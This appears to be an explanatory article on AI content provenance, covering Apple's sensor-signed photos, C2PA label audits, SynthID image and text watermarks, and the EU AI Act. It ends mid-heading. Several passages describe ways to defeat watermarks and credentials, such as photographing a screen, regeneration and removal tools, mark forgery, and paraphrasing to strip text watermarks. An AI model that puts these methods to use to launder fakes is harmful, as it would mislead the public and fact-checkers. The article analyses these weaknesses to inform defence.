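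Another of Schneier's readers quotes Apple's warning that a photo shared before development may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, whatever the zoom setting. If the clerk zooms in on the envelope and sends the undeveloped file to a reporter, she could reveal her phone's serial number and the colleague standing at the edge of the room.

Apple designed the system so that outsiders can't tell whether several images came from the same phone, which protects photographers but also withholds information investigators need. Suppose three reference images of the bribe appear, taken from different angles. As with the three videos of the mayor, their value depends on whether they are independent. They could come from three witnesses or from one person walking around a staged scene with one phone, so an investigator has to find the witnesses or look for other evidence that they exist.

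Some photographers will want the reverse of what Apple offers. A press photographer selling a picture needs to prove who took it, and a newspaper may trust the picture mainly because it knows who took it.

### A photograph of a screen

The simplest way to fool Reference Image is to photograph an AI-generated picture. A forger generates an image of the mayor taking the envelope, displays it on a good screen and photographs the screen in Reference mode. The sensor did capture the light from the screen, so every signature is correct.

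The time bounds are correct too, but they show when the forger photographed the screen. An old war photograph copied this way would get a recent date.

Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised the problem soon after the white paper appeared, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Gregory raises it too, noting that the white paper doesn't specify whether Apple's fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens, although specialist apps for recording evidence have done so for some time.

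A model that checks only whether the data came from a genuine Apple sensor would not catch a photograph of a screen, because a genuine sensor recorded it. Apple would need to look for something else, such as a lack of depth, as Sony does. Viewers are unlikely to notice the difference. When researchers asked people to tell real photographs from photographs of a mid-range television, they were right about half the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

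heise online's reason for playing down this kind of trick doesn't apply here. Reference Image is meant to give an unknown person's picture credibility, so the trick matters much more.

The signature still makes forgery harder. A forger now needs a suitable screen, patience and a phone that starts at $1,199, whereas a typed request used to be enough. This should stop most casual hoaxers, but probably not a political rival who wants the mayor out of office. One phone can also photograph as many fakes as its owner likes, at least until Apple notices and revokes them.

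iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) notes that the system also can't detect a staged scene or a misleading presentation. The 1920 photographs of cardboard fairies would have passed verification. So would a genuine photograph of the mayor accepting a birthday card, even if the caption falsely called it a bribe.

Captions with the wrong date are easier to expose, because viewers can compare them with the time bounds. But a reference image doesn't need to record a location, so someone could take a real picture of police charging a crowd and post it that evening with a caption that names another city.

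### Relying on Apple

Apple designs the sensor, certifies its key, issues the time tokens, develops the picture, signs it and decides whether to revoke it. A skeptical reader of Schneier's blog observed that Apple, not the photographer, now vouches for the picture. Another reader thought Apple could have done all this with C2PA, which other companies' products can already read.

Apple's main answer, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Apple Reference Image*, is that outside experts can examine the server software that develops the negatives and verify that it doesn't alter them. They may not be able to do this thoroughly. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent analysis from May, found that most of the system's specifications are public but that Apple doesn't provide reproducible builds. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and confirm that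 it gives exactly the program the company runs. Without one, researchers have to work out what the finished program does by taking it apart.

Outsiders have nevertheless found at least one serious flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a vulnerability for which Apple paid the discoverer $150,000. This was in July, before Reference Image launched, and it was not an attack on the photographs, but it shows that the servers can have security flaws.

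Nobody appears to have publicly forged a reference image by breaking the sensor's signature or the servers' checks. That is mildly encouraging, since Horshack needed only about a week with the Nikon. But the phones have been on sale for less than three months, and forgers who can photograph a screen have little reason to try a harder attack.

For now, few witnesses could use the system. It works only with the main camera on the two Pro models and produces only still photographs, while much disputed evidence is video. Apple (2026) announced viewing tools for iPhones, iPads and Macs. It also plans to add Google's SynthID watermark to most edited images, a separate measure for identifying AI edits.

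At launch, Reference Image was also unavailable in China, where Apple cited regulatory requirements. In the European Union, people could develop and view reference images but not take them.

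## What social platforms do with the labels

A signature on a photograph is useful only if it reaches the people who look at the picture. Most of them would see the clerk's photograph of the mayor on a social platform. Platforms usually delete the manifest along with the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the image.

A platform could read the manifest before deleting it and show viewers a label, or it could keep the manifest so that viewers could check it themselves. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of both. In October 2025, reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it had a Content Credential issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not real, in a description that viewers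 had to click to open. The owners of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn all sat on C2PA's steering committee.

### The Indicator audits

The same month, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta published a much larger test, *Tech platforms promised to label AI content* (2025), in Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Over three weeks, they shared 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or about 33%.

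Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled AI videos only when they came from its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Indicator reported that Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and described labeling as a work in progress.

Mantzarlis repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items, made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105, or 14%, and was the only platform that did not improve. Mantzarlis wrote in Indicator that the process felt like a slot machine, though the failures were not random.

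Most of them came from mismatched formats. OpenAI and Google record that a picture is AI-generated in a C2PA manifest. Meta's generator instead recorded this in an ordinary, unsigned metadata field defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. IPTC (2026) concluded from the audit that LinkedIn read manifests but not the ordinary field, while Instagram did the reverse. Pinterest checked both, but its software could not interpret Google's manifests, which used a different version of the standard from OpenAI's.

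LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but LinkedIn caught everything from Google and OpenAI and missed Meta's output, while Pinterest missed Google's. A forger who knows which generator a platform misses can use that one every time, so a 67% score doesn't mean a forger has a two-in-three chance of getting caught.

The upload device also made a difference, probably because a phone app and a website process a file differently before sending it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main promoters of C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the manifest but sometimes use it internally without displaying it to users. When Young and colleagues shared one signed AI picture on five platforms in February 2026, LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the user chose to add it.

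IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata, which would take little effort. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, said the platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it".

### What changed by September

Platforms have since improved their labeling. In May 2026, YouTube began automatically detecting and labeling realistic AI videos, and moved the labels from the description to where viewers would see them. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026), creators can remove a label they think is wrong, unless the video was made with YouTube's own tools or has a manifest describing it as fully AI-generated.

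TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July. In its announcement, C2PA (2026) says TikTok has labeled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total includes items labeled through Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' disclosures, but it doesn't measure how many AI items TikTok missed.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how often four platforms label AI-generated content. On September 21, they used ten popular generators to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded them and checked for labels a day later. Instagram had labeled 14 of the 17, TikTok 10 and X 7. YouTube, which took only the videos, had labeled 5 of 8. Overall, the platforms labeled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

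Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is partly due to a different mix of generators, and the test used a single account. But Instagram now labeled files from OpenAI and Google, so it had probably started reading signals it had not read before. Some of the old gaps remained. TikTok did not label a picture generated with Runway, although the picture had a credential anyone could check.

These tests were easy for the platforms, because the researchers left every marking in place and 15 of the 17 files had a machine-readable one. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 ordinary posts from the same four platforms, mostly by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined 500 by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes among the 400 of these that came from news and politics keywords, and only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a label.

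The sample is small, and the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication, so they may have missed the best fakes. But the deepfakes they did find had a median of 160,000 views. Fact-checkers who looked only at false claims found an even lower rate of labeling. In Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation had a visible label.

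Reposting a file can remove its markings, though some creators presumably remove them on purpose. When Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their test files and downloaded them again, most of the original markings were gone. Those that survived were mainly signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. Someone who saves a labeled video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore upload a file with no readable credential, without intending to deceive anybody. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently added a new credential to downloaded files.

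### How few genuine pictures are signed

The audits measured labels on AI content. For an honest photographer, it matters more how many genuine pictures have a credential when somebody sees them.

More and more devices can sign the images they capture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to do so. Nikon, Sony and Fujifilm followed, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* counts Google's Pixel 10 and a professional Sony video camera, the PXW-Z300, among the advances of 2025. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added C2PA credentials to pictures edited with AI but not to plain photographs, which PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) calls backward.

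Very few of these signatures reach readers. Every month, IPTC downloads photographs from major news sites around the world and checks them for manifests. In July 2026, it found manifests on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22% (IPTC, *C2PA content credentials*, 2026). OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. None had a camera maker's certificate. Two manifests failed validation, one because the file had changed after signing and the other because its certificate had expired.

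By November 1, the share had risen to 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) also reports that only 9.9% of the images had any of IPTC's ordinary metadata, which news organizations use for captions and credits. This suggests that publishers' software strips metadata in general, including C2PA's. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), a blog post by a supporter of the standard, blames social media and professional publishing software for making it hard to find even one signed photograph online.

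A few organizations sign what they publish. Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster told a meeting in Tokyo this autumn that it had used C2PA in production for a year, according to IPTC. On October 6, 2026, the British government announced a trial lasting a few weeks, described in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. The public, journalists and fact-checkers can put a signed file into a free tool to see who made it, whether anyone edited it and whether it came from an official channel. The check works only if the file still has its manifest attached when they receive it.

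### What a missing credential means

Suppose a viewer sees a picture with no credential. The likelihood ratio from the first section shows how much this should count against it:

likelihood ratio = P(no credential, if genuine) ÷ P(no credential, if fabricated)

If fabricated pictures almost never have a valid credential presenting them as photographs, the ratio's denominator is close to 1, and the ratio is about the share of genuine pictures that are unsigned. If 5% of genuine pictures are signed, the ratio is 0.95, and a missing credential is almost no evidence of fabrication. If 80% are signed, the ratio is 0.2, and a missing credential is strong evidence.

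In the example of the 1,000 accused mayors, there were 50 genuine videos and 225 fakes once fakes became easy to make, so a video had about an 18% chance of being genuine. If 5% of the genuine videos are signed, about 47 genuine ones remain unsigned alongside the 225 fakes, and an unsigned video still has a 17% chance of being genuine. If 80% are signed, only ten genuine ones remain unsigned, and the chance falls to 4%. The ten witnesses who filmed those are as honest as the other 40, but they used an old phone or sent the video through an app that removed the manifest.

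The assumption about fakes has little effect on the second ratio, the one for a missing credential. If forgers got valid camera signatures for one fake in 20, that ratio would rise only from 0.2 to 0.21. But that much forgery would make having a credential far less valuable as evidence, as the Nikon case suggested.

The share of pictures still signed when the viewer sees them matters more. If 80% of genuine pictures were signed when taken but only one in ten of those kept the signature through uploading, 8% would arrive signed and the ratio would be 0.92. A viewer who knew that most phones sign their pictures, but not that platforms strip the signatures, would be far too suspicious of unsigned ones. At present, the ratio for a picture on a news site is above 0.99.

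The relevant share of signed content also depends on the source. If the British government signed every video it published, an unsigned video on its website would be suspicious, even if hardly anyone else used the standard. The trial covers only some content, so this doesn't apply yet. An unsigned video from a village where nobody owns a new phone would be no more suspicious than before, even if 80% of the world's pictures were signed. A busy moderator or judge might well make the mistake of applying the worldwide average to both.

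WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) warns that people might trust one journalist's picture and not another's because only the first journalist had access to the right tools, and that courts might dismiss evidence of human rights violations because it lacks cryptographic metadata. WITNESS thinks much of what is online will never have a traceable origin, because older material predates the technology and anyone can use open-source AI tools that add no markings. It argues that nobody should automatically discredit content for lacking a credential.

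Some witnesses will also have good reason not to sign. In July 2026, WITNESS published a study of seven scenarios in which exploiting Content Credentials could expose people's identities or lead to profiling or surveillance. To a viewer, a person who turns off the feature to stay safe looks the same as a forger who never had a signature.

Anyone can remove the metadata that identifies a picture as AI-generated, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a checker could deter this only by treating missing metadata as suspicious. Genuine pictures would then need credentials to avoid suspicion. So the more platforms rely on metadata to catch AI content, the more they penalize honest people whose pictures have none.

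### How people read the labels

People scrolling through a feed seem to draw conclusions from a missing label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and Europe news posts and asked whether each claim was true. Some posts had real photographs and others had AI-generated pictures. Both kinds of image appeared with true and false claims. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on the AI pictures, and one saw labels with some mistakes.

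As their supporters hope, the labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI pictures, but only slightly. People rejected 82.1% of these claims without labels and 84.9% with them. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

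They appear to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and no label as "true". In the group with mistakes, people more often believed false claims when the AI picture had no label. But a real photograph with a misleading caption gets no label, so a missing label doesn't show that a claim is true. Trusting unlabelled pictures also gives forgers another reason to strip the markings from their pictures.

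Several other experiments looked for the same effect on unlabeled content. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI images, and asked whether the events had really happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. A label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabeled images by about 0.02. The label's wording, "AI-generated" or "Misleading", made no difference.

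On those figures, labeling one fake in six leaves the average credibility of fakes unchanged, because the five unlabeled fakes together gain about as much credibility as the labeled one loses. Instagram labeled a smaller share than that in March. Labeling a third of fakes would lower their average credibility. This estimate is rough because the increase in credibility for unlabeled AI images was too small to distinguish from chance. The increase was clearer for real photographs, where it does no harm.

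*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar pattern from two experiments with 11,044 people. Labeling only some AI images made the unlabeled content seem more authentic, and labels reduced belief in posts even when the claims were true. But in *It Works When It Works*, seeing labels made people think that unlabeled images were more authentic while also making them more skeptical in general, so the total effect on unlabeled AI images was close to zero. There is therefore fairly good evidence that unlabeled content gains credibility, but the gain is small and may not appear everywhere.

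Labels on genuine pictures have had better results. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway looked at previews of news articles, some with a label describing the image's origin. The labels made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. A label would presumably have made Horshack's pug seem more credible too.

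News organizations may need help showing that their photographs are real. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who did were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and rated its quality lower by a similar amount.

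## Google's SynthID watermark and the hoax photograph of Mitch McConnell

In early July 2026, people on Reddit and X shared a picture that seemed to show US Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky in a hospital bed, in great distress and covered in tubes. McConnell had gone to the hospital on June 14 and had hardly appeared in public since, so many people were ready to believe it. According to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes concluded on July 8 that AI had generated the picture.

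TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reports that Snopes found SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content, in the hoax photograph of Mitch McConnell. Users had already taken screenshots of the picture and reposted them. A screenshot removes a Content Credential, but the SynthID mark survived because it was in the pixels.

Another fact-checking site, Lead Stories, ran a copy through OpenAI's public checking tool. Payne (2026) explains in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* that the tool found a SynthID mark showing that the picture came from OpenAI's software. Payne also noticed tubes that merged into the hospital gown and found no credible news report that matched the picture.

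OpenAI started adding SynthID to its images on May 19, according to its announcement, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The post that Payne examined went up on July 7. A picture made with ChatGPT two months earlier would not have had a SynthID mark.

TNW calls the McConnell case the watermark's first high-profile success, which is doubtful. Six months earlier, The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) mentioned that SynthID had exposed a fake photograph of the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But the watermark did work as its designers intended in the McConnell case.

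### Putting a mark into a picture

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced SynthID in 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures, which uses two neural networks. The encoder adds the watermark to a finished picture without visibly changing it. The decoder gives any picture a score for whether it contains the watermark.

Other systems add the watermark while generating the picture, which can avoid any loss of quality. Google chose to add it afterwards so that one detector would work for all its image models, including future ones.

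Engineers train the encoder and decoder by marking a picture, applying random edits to the marked and unmarked versions, and penalizing the decoder when it confuses them. Training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that make this average penalty as small as possible:

average of [ penalty(g(edit(f(x))), "marked") + penalty(g(edit(x)), "unmarked") ], while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked one, and d measures how different they look to a person. The limit ε keeps the mark invisible. A higher limit would allow a stronger mark that survives more editing, but people might see it.

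The mark can also contain a message, called the payload, which might identify the company whose generator made the picture. A longer message is harder to recover after someone edits the picture, so designers have to balance the message's length against the mark's strength and the picture's quality.

To test whether the watermark was invisible, Gowal's team looked at marked and unmarked pictures side by side and tried to pick the marked one. They aimed for a success rate near 50%, the same as guessing. They also looked closely at logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs, where a change is easier to see. Some pictures may be too plain to mark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists "Not enough details to watermark" as one reason for an unclear result.

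### How many wrong bits to allow

An invented watermark, simpler than SynthID, makes the statistics easier to follow. Suppose a generator hides the same secret string of 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1, in every picture. The detector reads 32 bits from a picture and compares them with the secret string. In an unmarked picture, each bit has a 50% chance of matching, so all 32 match in only about one picture in 4.3 billion.

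Editing a marked picture may flip some of its bits, so the detector has to allow a few errors. If it allows up to k wrong bits, the chance that it flags an unmarked picture is:

P(false alarm) = [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,k)] ÷ 2³²

C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 32. If the detector allows up to two wrong bits, 529 of the 4.3 billion possible strings count as a match, and the detector gives about 1.2 false alarms per 10 million pictures. If it allows up to six, more than a million strings count, and it gives about 2.7 false alarms per 10,000 pictures.

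Allowing more errors also lets the detector find more damaged marks. If an edit has a 10% chance of flipping each bit, a detector that allows two errors finds 37% of the edited pictures, and one that allows six finds 96%. A fact-checker with a single suspicious picture might well choose six. But a platform that scanned 100 million genuine photographs a day would wrongly flag nearly 27,000 of them at that setting, compared with about 12 if it allowed two errors.

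Real detectors can't rely on this formula because, as Gowal and colleagues warn, the bits a decoder reads usually don't behave like fair coin flips. If some bits tend to come out the same way in ordinary photographs, far more unmarked pictures may match than the formula predicts.

They therefore compare each picture's score with the scores of pictures they know to be unmarked. Suppose they have 9,999 of these, and nine score at least as high as the suspicious picture. Counting the suspicious picture, that makes 10 in 10,000, so an unmarked picture would score this high about 0.1% of the time. They make the same comparison with pictures they know to be marked. If the score is plausible for either kind, the detector can report the result as inconclusive.

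### Ordinary edits and deliberate removal

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID on 10,000 photographs, using a version offered to partner companies. They applied 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as crops, rotations, compression, filters and added text, and set the detector so that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

SynthID's detector found the watermark in 99.98% of pictures edited at random strengths and 99.72% of those edited at the harshest settings. The best of the seven other watermarks in the test scored 91% and 83%. On pictures with several edits combined at full strength, SynthID scored 98% and the next best scored 56%.

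Google ran this test itself, but screenshots of the McConnell picture support its result. The watermark doesn't always survive, however. EBU (2026), a guide to detectors from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that SynthID's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Photographing a screen also gets a fake past Apple's Reference Image, so a forger could use one such photograph to remove the watermark and get a valid signature.

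These edits happen without anyone trying to remove the watermark. A determined forger can have another AI model regenerate the picture, which may remove the watermark while leaving the scene looking much the same. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID resist weak, readily available tools of this type, but they give no success rates. They consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale.

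Removal attacks have worked well against watermarks from academic research. In Erasing the Invisible, a competition at the 2024 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, teams tried to remove hidden marks without spoiling the pictures. The winners removed more than 95% of the marks. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked several research watermarks without access to their detectors, and afterwards none was detected more than 43% of the time.

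In 2026 a developer using the name Aloshdenny published code that he said could weaken SynthID marks in some images or add them to others. AI Directory's *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened* reports that Google disputed this, saying the tool could not reliably remove the mark. An unreliable tool could still help a forger, who needs only one copy without a detectable mark and can check it with the public detector before posting it.

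Google limits each Gemini user to about 10 image checks a day, which makes such checking slow. It could also update the decoder to catch a new attack, but it can't change the watermarks in pictures people have already downloaded. A weakness in the encoder would therefore affect all of those pictures permanently.

### What the impossibility proof assumes

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can resist every attacker, given two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered output still answers the original request as well. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that a long series of them can turn any good output into practically any other.

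An attacker who keeps only the changes that preserve quality will then end up with an output almost unrelated to the original. The detector will flag it no more often than it flags unmarked content. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even need to know which watermark the generator used.

Both assumptions become more realistic as AI models get better at judging and editing pictures. But the proof doesn't rule out watermarks that survive a fixed list of edits, such as the 30 kinds used to measure Gowal and colleagues' published detection rates. It also doesn't establish that the attack takes few resources.

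The attacker may end up with a different picture, though still a good one for the same request. A hoaxer may accept any picture of a man in a hospital bed who looks like McConnell. Someone who wants to keep a particular face, room and pose has far fewer acceptable pictures to move between, and may not be able to get from one to another through small changes.

The proof also doesn't matter when nobody tries to remove the watermark. The maker of the McConnell picture apparently didn't try, or tried and failed.

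### Watermarks in text

A sentence has far fewer places to hide a signal than a photograph does. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, that the company is adding to its Claude models.

A language model writes by choosing one word after another from a list of likely candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would do, and normally a random number determines which one is used. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they match the ones the key would produce.

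In a simplified version, the key gives every candidate word a score of 0 or 1 that depends on the preceding words. The model draws two words from its usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if they tie. If the two words are different, there is a 75% chance that at least one scores 1. If they are the same, the chance is 50%, as in unmarked text. If the draws differ 40% of the time, 60% of the words in marked text will score 1 (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5).

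The gap between 60% and 50% is hard to detect in a short text. An unmarked email of 100 words will contain 60 or more that score 1 about 3% of the time, by chance. A teacher or employer who used this threshold on 1,000 honest emails would wrongly accuse about 30 people. In an unmarked letter of 400 words, the chance that 240 or more score 1 is only about 4 in 100,000.

Longer text doesn't make the watermark much easier to detect when the words are predictable. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's "Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Both draws give the same word, so the watermark can't affect which one is chosen. Computer code has the same problem, because a different word would often break the program.

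Paraphrasing removes the signal from the words it replaces and disturbs it in the words just after them, because their scores depended on what came before. If rewriting leaves the signal in only a quarter of the 400 words, about 210 of the 400 should score 1, and unmarked text scores at least that high 17% of the time. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark. CREATe (2026) reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer soon released a tool that he says can remove it.

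OpenAI is adding a text watermark for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the European Union. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests show editing can weaken the watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Google and OpenAI are both responding to EU law. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) also considers alternatives, such as having providers log what their models write.

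A text watermark doesn't show that a machine came up with the content. If a witness writes a statement in Spanish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation is fully marked. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" for this reason. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to selected organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and universities.

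### Each company looks for its own marks

Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, reports that by May 2026 Google had put SynthID marks in more than 100 billion images and videos, five times the total in Richardson's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. These totals don't measure what share of AI-generated pictures are marked, and many open-source generators add no mark.

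Google and OpenAI both use the SynthID watermark, but they don't share a detector. Gemini, the chatbot Google directs the public to for checks, recognizes only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's checker recognizes only marks from OpenAI's. Anyone who asked Gemini about the McConnell picture would probably have learned that it had no SynthID mark from Google, which was correct but didn't show whether another company's tool had made it. Meta has its own watermark and detector, and TikTok's detector covers tools made by its parent company, ByteDance. Someone with a picture from an unknown source therefore has to try each checker in turn.

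These detectors also perform unevenly. According to EBU, Reuters found in July that Meta's tool failed to recognize some of Meta's own AI images after cropping, one of the most common edits people make before sharing a picture. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, but that heavy cropping might remove the signal.

Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a broader test that followed in August. Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose tools generate images, video or audio. Seven seemed to have no dedicated detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized every test image from its own generator.

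Other failures have nothing to do with the watermark. In January 2026, the White House posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. An official had already posted a version of the same scene in which she looked composed. The Intercept asked Gemini to check the White House version for SynthID. Gemini said that Google's AI had altered the picture, and The Intercept published a story about it. When reporters asked again, Gemini called the picture authentic without mentioning SynthID. The third time, it said SynthID showed that Google's AI had not made the picture.

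Google couldn't explain why the answers differed. Gemini was the only easy way for the public to check for the watermark, so The Intercept couldn't tell which answer was wrong.

Lead Stories found a more regular fault in July. Its co-founder Maarten Schenk uploaded a genuine photograph and an AI picture in the same Gemini chat, and did the same with videos. Schenk (2026) explains in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* that Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when he asked about the second, so it labelled a genuine photograph as AI-generated if he had uploaded a fake first. Google said on July 16 that it had fixed the fault, and Lead Stories found the same in its own tests.

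Schenk suspects that the trouble came from putting the detector inside a chatbot instead of offering it separately, as OpenAI does. A detection rate of 99.98% is little help if the chatbot reports the result for a different file. In *Fauci rumors, spotting AI images and more*, Snopes, which uses SynthID in almost all its stories about fake images, advises against relying on it alone.

### The photograph with no mark

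On July 12, four days after Snopes exposed the hoax, McConnell's office released a real photograph. It showed him in a rehabilitation facility, holding a newspaper beside his wife, Elaine Chao. Many users of X, including the conservative activist Laura Loomer, said it looked AI-generated. Others said it dated from a hospital stay in 2023, and X's chatbot Grok repeated the claim.

Some people shared a supposed close-up of the newspaper, full of garbled text. According to Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, the close-up was AI-generated. Enlarging the real photograph only makes the blurry print bigger. The page's layout matches the *Washington Post* sports section of July 12, which helps date the photograph, a little like Apple's time token, because nobody could have held that page in 2023.

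In *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, McCullough (2026) checked the photograph with Google's and OpenAI's tools, and neither found a mark. The result was correct but unlikely to persuade doubters, because a fake from another generator would have given the same result.

OpenAI treats a check that finds nothing as inconclusive, but Google tells users on its help page that if a picture has no SynthID mark, Google's AI didn't create or edit it. Further down the page, Google acknowledges that the mark may be undetectable after many alterations, so its first statement is too strong.

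McCullough needed other evidence. Hany Farid examined the faces, lighting and shading, and Matthew Stamm of Drexel University analyzed the pixels. Neither found any sign of AI. Stamm advised people who still had doubts to look for other photographs, though at that point McConnell's office was the only source.

The example of the accused mayors shows why finding a watermark is much more informative than finding none. Once forgery was cheap, there were 50 genuine videos and 225 fakes, so a video had an 18% chance of being genuine. Suppose half the fakes come from generators that add a watermark, and 90% of those watermarks survive until somebody checks, so the detector finds one in 45% of the fakes. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine videos.

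It will flag about 101 fakes and, on average, 0.05 genuine videos, so a flagged video has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being genuine. The unflagged videos consist of about 124 fakes and almost all 50 genuine ones, so the absence of a flag raises the chance that a video is genuine only from 18% to 29%.

### Marks on genuine pictures

This calculation assumes that marks get onto genuine videos only by accident, but a guilty mayor has good reason to add them on purpose. If his allies mark five of the 50 genuine videos, the chance that a flagged video is genuine rises from 0.05% to 5%. If they mark 25, it rises to 20%, slightly higher than for a video that nobody has checked. A mark then no longer counts against a video, even though the detector reads marks as accurately as before.

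In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2025) transferred watermarks from two research systems onto real images. They needed only one marked picture and had no access to the generator that made it. Their method exploits watermarks built into the generation process, so it doesn't show that anyone can forge SynthID. If true, Aloshdenny's disputed claim about adding marks would be more serious for SynthID than his claim about weakening them.

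Gowal and colleagues try to prevent copying by making each mark depend on the picture that contains it, so that a mark lifted from one picture shouldn't work in another. They also suggest that the company store a fingerprint of every picture it generates, and trust a mark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. A genuine photograph with a copied mark would fail that test. But the storage is expensive, and false matches become more common as the database grows, so the company might have to delete older fingerprints.

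This would still not stop the reversal attack that Young and colleagues described, because the AI tool adds a real watermark to the genuine photograph it edits, and the company would store the edited picture's fingerprint like any other. According to Google's help page, a SynthID mark means that Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of a picture, so the mayor's allies would only have to change enough of the photograph to leave a detectable mark.

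## The European Union's duty to mark AI output

The European Union's AI Act now requires companies in Europe to mark AI output, which they used to do voluntarily with watermarks and Content Credentials. Article 50 divides this duty between providers, the companies that offer AI systems, and deployers, the people and organizations that use them professionally.

Providers must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark identifying them as artificial. The mark doesn't have to be visible to people. Deployers must tell people that a deepfake is artificial no later than when they first see or hear it. Deployers must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest was written by AI.

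### Exceptions, fines and dates

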